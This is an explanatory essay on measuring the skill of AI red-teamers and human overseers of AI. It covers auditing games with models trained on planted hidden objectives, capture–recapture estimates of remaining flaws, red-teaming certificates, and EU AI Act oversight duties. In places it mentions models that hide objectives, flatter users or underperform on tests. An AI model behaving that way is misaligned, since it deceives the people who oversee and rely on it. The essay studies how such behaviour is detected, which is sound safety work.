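A team's result is poor evidence of each member's skill, just as a laboratory's average can hide one weak reader of Pap smears. If three people each have a 30% chance of finding a flaw, and their chances are independent, the team has a 66% chance. Anthropic got a similar gain from AI agents. Its investigator solved the 2025 game 13% of the time when working alone, and 42% of the time when the company ran many copies and combined their findings. Four independent copies would have been enough to reach 42% if the system always recognised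 a right answer. The copies probably shared some of the same wrong ideas, since the agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses.

An employer who wants to assess individual red-teamers could ask each team member to write down their findings before the team meets. To separate the red-teamers' skill from the effect of their tools, the employer could have several of them examine similar models, each sometimes with the full set of tools and sometimes through ordinary conversation only.

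### Planted flaws and natural ones

Skill at finding planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes it in ways that a tester can exploit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the original models. The differences revealed what the researchers had trained each model to do, even when the text being processed was unrelated to that training. The paper describes these traces as stronger than those left by realistic training, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training material as possible.

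Planted flaws can also be artificially hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined some models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. One model could no longer explain itself, so asking for its reasons was useless. The models had also become worse at general conversation. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, the rule tended to become easier to detect with one of the nine tools they tried in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

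Success in finding a flaw in one model may not carry over to another model with the same flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues made a copy of the 2025 model using a different base model and different training. Two ways of questioning the original had revealed information about its aim in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but both almost never worked on the copy. A red-teamer who had used them to pass a test on the original could easily have failed on the copy.

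Software security has had this problem for longer. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that automatically inserted bugs may not look like the ones programmers write and may contain, for example, variable names no person would choose. People who evaluate automatic bug-finding tools therefore usually report results on real programs as well as inserted bugs.

An examiner could also test red-teamers on an old version of a model with a flaw that was discovered only after release. Candidates who had read about the flaw would have an advantage, so the developer would have to choose one that it had fixed without publicity. There is some evidence, at least for AI agents, that skill at finding planted flaws carries over to natural ones. Anthropic's agent for broad searches found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, and it also found unexpected behaviour in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted. But the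 70% rate may not hold for natural flaws, because nobody knows how many of those the agent missed.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch are marked. This method, called capture–recapture, came into use in software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. It estimates the number of flaws without requiring anyone to plant any.

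Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give the formula for two inspectors:

estimated total = (flaws found by the first × flaws found by the second) ÷ flaws found by both

Suppose one red-teamer finds 30 flaws in a model and another finds 20, with 10 in common. The second red-teamer found a third of the first one's flaws. If she also found a third of all the flaws in the model, her 20 are a third of 60, which matches the formula, 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60. Together they found 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 different flaws, so about 20 remain unfound.

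The method also estimates each person's hit rate on natural flaws, which a certificate requires. In this example, the second red-teamer's hit rate is about 33%. The first found 10 of the 20 flaws that the second found, so his hit rate is about 50%.

Everything depends on the overlap:

| Flaws in common | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 300 | 252 |
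| 10 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 18 | 32 | 33 | 1 |

An overlap of 2 might mean that the model has hundreds of flaws, or that one person tested medical advice while the other tested code. Even if all the assumptions hold, chance gives the estimate of 60 a standard error of about 10.

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the two people search independently. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, 25 easy and 75 hard. Each red-teamer finds 20 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones, and they have 16 in common, all easy. The formula gives 24 × 24 ÷ 16 = 36. They have found 32 different flaws, so they conclude that 4 remain, but 68 do. Each appears to have a hit rate of 67%, but the true rate is 24%. The estimate is worst for the hard flaws, which a developer most needs a good red-teamer to find.

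Software inspectors encountered this error in practice. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that the method underestimated the remaining faults because its assumptions did not fully hold, and they proposed a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommended versions that account for some flaws being harder to find than others. But even the best of these occasionally gave extremely high or low estimates, and a manager can't tell from the estimate alone when that has happened.

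AI tools could make the underestimates worse. If two red-teamers use the same automated tool, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and the large overlap in their findings will make the search look nearly complete. An employer using capture–recapture should therefore choose people with different tools and methods, have each of them search the whole model, and treat the estimated total as a minimum. The employer could also plant a few hard flaws. If nobody finds them, an estimate that few flaws remain is probably wrong.

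A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about the number of flaws than about how often users will meet a new one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next test session will show a new kind of failure. It compares its method with limits based on the older Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings something new is about 1.2%. This figure describes how complete the search is rather than how skilled the red-teamers are, and it applies only if future sessions resemble the test sessions, which an attacker's will not.

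### Certificates for red-teamers

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their computer systems and report how they did it. Practical exams for this work require candidates to do the same to systems set up for the purpose. OffSec, a security training company, uses this format for its AI Red Teamer certificate. Candidates have 24 hours for the exam and another 24 to submit their report. The report template has a section for each computer the candidate broke into, and OffSec marks the report for correctness and completeness. *AI-300*, the course that leads to the exam, costs at least $1,749 and covers attacks on language models, groups of AI agents and the infrastructure around them.

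A penetration-style exam tests more than knowledge, because candidates have to do the work. They also can't easily bluff, because they have either got into a computer or not. But breaking into a system that contains an AI model is a different skill from discovering that the model flatters its users or underperforms on tests. The teams in the auditing games had legitimate access to the models from the start, and the hard part was working out what the models had learned. A company that wants someone to look for hidden objectives should not rely on a penetration-style exam alone.

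Learn Prompting, another training company, offers a certificate called AIRTP+. According to the company's *AI Red Teaming* page, the certificate lasts one year, and candidates who fail can retake the exam once for free. As with the doctors' licensing exam, the retake gives weak candidates another chance to pass by luck.

Before relying on either certificate, an employer should ask the issuer for evidence of its reliability and validity. An issuer could test validity by having people who passed and people who failed examine the same released model, then comparing how many developer-confirmed flaws each group finds. The employer should also ask whether the exam ever includes a system with no flaws to find. Candidates who know that every system has a flaw never have to decide when to stop looking or defend reporting that they found nothing.

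## The EU AI Act's requirement for competent overseers

The European Union's AI Act will soon require many employers to have competent people oversee their high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as a safety component in a medical device. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

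### What providers and deployers have to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
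- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

A provider can mostly meet the last two by adding buttons. The others depend on how overseers think, which a provider can influence but not control. The duty on automation bias also requires very little, because people can be aware of the bias and still show it. The clinicians in the knee-scan trial had been trained with examples of the AI's mistakes, but many still followed its wrong advice.

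Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer chooses the overseers and decides how many cases they review per hour, which probably matters more.

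A provider could address this through its instructions for use. Article 14 lets it specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the instructions for a hiring tool said that every overseer must first pass a test of error detection, the supermarket chain would have to arrange one. But providers have little commercial reason to add a requirement that makes their product harder to use.

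### Two people for a biometric match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. If a football stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match before the stadium acts on it.

Suppose the stadium's system produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and each reviewer confirms 90% of the correct matches and 20% of the wrong ones. With one reviewer, the stadium turns away 810 banned fans and 20 innocent visitors. If two independent reviewers must both confirm a match, it turns away 729 banned fans and 4 innocent visitors. The second reviewer therefore prevents 16 wrongful refusals, but the number of banned fans let in rises from 90 to 171.

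If the second reviewer copies the first, the stadium still acts on all 20 wrong matches. The Act's Recital 73, one of the explanatory notes that help courts interpret the law, makes such copying hard to rule out. It allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic records of the separate checks could be enough, though such records show that two people clicked "confirm", not whether the second one looked at the faces.

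An inspector could learn more by counting how often the two reviewers disagree. In the example, the second reviewer would reject 97 of the 830 matches that the first had confirmed, or about 12%. If the records contain almost no rejections, either both reviewers are excellent or the second is not really checking. The inspector could find out which by planting a few mismatches and seeing whether the second reviewer rejects them.

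The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The case for the exception is that police sometimes have to act quickly. But a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so a country that uses the exception has more need to test the single reviewer who remains.

### Competence without a pass mark

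Neither article specifies how a deployer should establish that an overseer is competent, so "necessary" competence could mean anything from an hour's training to a proven ability to catch most errors. By contrast, American rules for testing people who read Pap smears specify the number of slides, the points for each answer, the pass mark and what happens to people who fail.

The Act's lack of a specified test is defensible, because it covers recruiters, radiologists, loan officers and border guards, and no single test would suit them all, whereas Pap smear readers all do much the same job. But the legislators could have required deployers to produce some evidence that their overseers could detect errors, and left the form of the test to each sector. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. After a complaint, a company that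 had given oversight no thought could describe whatever it had done as the best available option.

The Act's rules on AI literacy do not fill the gap. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Even then, as the law firm CMS noted in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, the Act did not make exams or certificates mandatory. (This CMS is not the American agency that oversees Pap smear testing.)

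In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A summary by the law firm Cooley (2026) describes the duty as shifting towards support from the Commission and member states. The official text gives them a supporting role but also keeps a duty on companies.

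Companies must still ensure that their overseers are competent. The sentence about not guaranteeing a specific level of AI literacy applies only to the obligation in Article 4, and the amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Recital 91 of the Act also says that overseers' competence should include an adequate level of AI literacy. A supermarket chain may therefore offer its cashiers a voluntary course on chatbots, but it must make sure that the recruiters who oversee its hiring system are competent to do so.

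### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed this, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text now gives these dates:

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
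| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The third row could exempt many overseers. According to the amendment's recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If a provider first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, a private employer could start using it in 2029 without meeting Article 26. Most AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long. How long it lasts depends on what counts as a significant change, and providers will have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

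The European Commission has also yet to issue guidance on what competence means, though the amended Act requires it to publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. In May 2026 its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covered which systems are high-risk, and the Commission promised later guidelines on what providers and deployers of those systems must do. Commission guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A ruling on what "necessary competence" means is probably years away.

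### The draft European standard

Companies will look to technical standards for the missing detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026, including a request that a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

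The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in August 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it as open for public comment until 7 October. That left less than three months to deal with the comments before the end-of-year target.

DIN sells the draft from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for free. Under the heading "Automation bias and human factors", one clause covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. The testing clause could be an important step beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness, but the heading does not show who would be tested. A provider might have to try out its interface on a group of volunteers, or a deployer might have to test its own overseers. Only the second kind of test would give any evidence of a particular overseer's competence.

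The clause also takes up less than a page, since it and the next main topic both start on page 21. That is enough space to require a test and state its purpose, but probably not to specify the number of planted errors, the answer key and the pass mark for every kind of system.

Another clause, less than a page long, sets competency requirements for "manual reviewers", and an earlier one covers ways of keeping reviewers independent. Both come under remote biometric identification, so they presumably apply to the two people who confirm a match and not to recruiters or radiologists.

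The draft separates three kinds of oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring a system continuously. A certifier would need a different test for each. Someone who reviews yesterday's loan decisions needs judgment and patience, and can be tested on a set of files. Someone who has to stop a machine within seconds of an alarm needs a timed simulation, and someone who watches a screen all day needs a test long enough to show whether their attention fades.

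Even a demanding standard might not settle what deployers must do. According to DIN's summary, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Those are usually providers, whereas Article 26 makes deployers responsible for finding competent overseers. The draft has a section on measures for deployers to carry out and a clause on training material for overseers, so it may still affect deployers indirectly through the provider's instructions.

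### Guidance from ISO, NIST and Spain

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in development. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a draft from November 2025, with comments due by February 2026. The standard's title includes the phrase "guidance for human oversight of AI systems". Guidance standards normally make recommendations rather than set requirements, so this one is unlikely to set a pass mark for overseers.

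In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Under one provision, MAP 3.4, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for ensuring that the people who operate AI systems are proficient. The provision also mentions relevant technical standards and certifications. It is more specific than Article 26, because an organisation has to write down what it means by proficiency. But the organisation has to assess only its process, and a well-documented process could still include an easy test.

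The most practical advice comes from a non-binding guide to Article 14 by Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), which suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode. When the deployer switches it on, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer analyses how its staff respond. In one example, a system that manages insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

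This is a test with seeded errors, so a regulator's reading of Article 14 can include one. The guide also recommends evaluating people after training to check that they have absorbed it. The guide does not specify how many errors to plant, how to count false alarms or what to do with a doctor who fails.

AESIA wants the forced-error mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. That caution is sensible for insulin doses, but it means doctors will know they are being tested, unlike airport screeners, who meet planted threats in their ordinary work. A hiring system could plant errors in live work more safely than an insulin pump, because a recruiter's wrong decision can't harm an invented applicant, and staff have days to remove the application before it affects anyone else.

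### Two ways to audit a hiring system

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between simple checklists and empirical tests of whether overseers catch errors. To see the difference, suppose that a supermarket chain uses an AI system to recommend which applicants to interview. Three recruiters review the recommendations and can overturn them. (The figures in this example are invented.)

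An auditor with a checklist would start by asking who the overseers are. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The auditor should also ask for:

- training records, with the dates and the material on this system's limitations and on automation bias
- the provider's instructions for use, and evidence that the recruiters have them
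- a demonstration that each recruiter's account can override a recommendation and stop the system
- a written statement that recruiters may overrule the system without a manager's approval
- the number of applications each recruiter reviews in a day
- the system's logs, which deployers generally have to keep for at least six months.

All this might take two days, and it can reveal serious problems. If a recruiter's account has no override button, for example, an assessor can tell that oversight is failing without running an experiment. A checklist is also easy to apply consistently across companies, and a small business can work through it without hiring a psychologist.

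Deciding what goes on the list is difficult. Langer and colleagues point out that the possible requirements are endless, from specific skills to the maximum length of an oversight shift. A longer list takes more work to check, and it still records the conditions for good oversight without measuring the result. If all three recruiters had taken the same course, held the same certificate and had the same permissions, the auditor would tick every box for each of them, even if some oversaw the system better than others.

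An auditor who took the empirical approach would give the recruiters 120 past applications, with the system's recommendations attached. In 40 of them, the recommendation is wrong. The recruiters work with their usual software and time limits. To make the answer key, three senior recruiters first judge each application against the written requirements for the job, without seeing the recommendation, and the auditor uses only applications on which they agree. The results might look like this, with the last two columns showing what the same rates would mean if 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong:

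| Recruiter | Wrong recommendations overturned (of 40) | Correct ones overturned (of 80) | d′ | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Errors introduced per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 8 | 1.96 | 38 | 95 |
| B | 14 | 2 | 1.57 | 18 | 24 |
| C | 14 | 24 | 0.14 | 18 | 285 |

Recruiters B and C catch the same number of errors, but they have different problems, and the checklist would have missed both. B can tell good recommendations from bad ones but is too reluctant to overrule the system, and may only need encouragement to do so more often. C is close to guessing and needs retraining or a different job.

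The last two columns show that even A introduces more errors than she corrects. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of error. If she mostly overturns rejections wrongly, the chain spends an hour on each interview it didn't need. If she mostly overturns recommendations to interview, good candidates lose their chance. An auditor would need to report the two separately. The company or the regulator would then have to decide how many needless interviews one rescued applicant is worth and set its own cut score, because the Act does not specify one.

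This test takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes per application, each recruiter spends 10 hours on it. If the senior recruiters take 10 minutes per application, their answer key takes another 60 hours, which brings the total to 90 hours, not counting the work of designing and analysing the study. Langer and colleagues stress that the person who does this work needs training in empirical research and that results from one setting may not carry over to another. They add that it may take several studies to reach a reliable conclusion about, for example, which kind of explanation helps overseers most.

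The test also can't show whether recruiters would notice discrimination. Suppose the system recommends interviews for 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. For a recruiter who has seen 100 of each, the expected gap of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap that size could easily be due to chance. After 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 2 points and the gap is clear, but only if the recruiter has kept count. A company should use statistics on all its applicants to find this kind of error, rather than rely on people who read one application at a time to notice it. It would first have to choose a definition of fairness because, as Langer and colleagues note, the various definitions can't all be satisfied at once.

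### Combining the two

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are unclear. But a fully ticked checklist looks clear, so a company with excellent paperwork and poor overseers would never have to take the test.

The system's logs are a better trigger. Suppose they show that the recruiters overturned 3 of the last 5,000 recommendations, and the provider documents a 5% error rate. About 250 of those recommendations were probably wrong, and the recruiters corrected at most 3 of them, so their hit rate at work is at most about 1%. The auditor can learn this in an afternoon without planting any errors. However, 300 overturned recommendations wouldn't show that the recruiters catch errors, because all 300 could have been correct. The estimate also assumes that the provider's error rate holds for this company's applicants.

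A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a checklist from every company, checking override rates, and ordering a seeded test where the rate is suspiciously low. It could also test a few companies at random, so that a company couldn't rule out a test by overturning the occasional recommendation for show.

Spain's forced-error mode could lower the cost of the tests. The provider could write the test cases and answer key once for hundreds of deployers, so a small business would pay only for its recruiters' time. But a shared test would leak more easily, and it would fit some employers' jobs better than others. The provider would also have a reason to plant easy errors, since high scores would make its product look safe, so an independent body would have to approve the test cases.

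### Checking the institution instead of the person

Some critics think the law relies too much on individual overseers. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the promise of human oversight gives governments cover for using faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

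A simple calculation supports Green's concern. If 300 of an algorithm's 1,000 decisions are wrong, an overseer who catches 75% of the errors, as recruiter A did, leaves 75. An algorithm that made only 50 errors would do less harm with no overseer. An agency that spends its money on certifying overseers for the first algorithm should have improved the algorithm instead, and the certificates may make the algorithm harder to criticise.

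In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes a different remedy. He assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and borrows safeguards that democracies use against fallible officials, including limited terms of office, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. At the supermarket chain, recruiters might have to renew their role as overseers every year, decide on doubtful applications in pairs, and explain in writing why they accepted or overturned a recommendation. The Act's rule on biometric matches is already a safeguard of this kind.

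The reply to both critics is that institutions still depend on capable people. If two reviewers each approve 90% of wrong outputs, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve 81% of them, so the second reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors the first missed. If each approves only 20%, the second catches four fifths. Collective decisions work much better when the people taking part can detect errors, and written reasons help only if somebody competent reads them.

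Like certification, Green's proposal requires testing overseers, because an agency can't show that its oversight works without measuring how many errors they catch. Under a certification scheme, a recruiter who fails gets more training or a different job. But if most recruiters fail, Green's argument implies that the agency should give up the algorithm or find another way to control it. A certification scheme should allow for that conclusion too.

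Article 26 is compatible with both views, since it lists authority and support alongside competence and training. A test can provide evidence about competence, but the deployer has to show separately that it gives its overseers enough time and backs them when they overrule the system.
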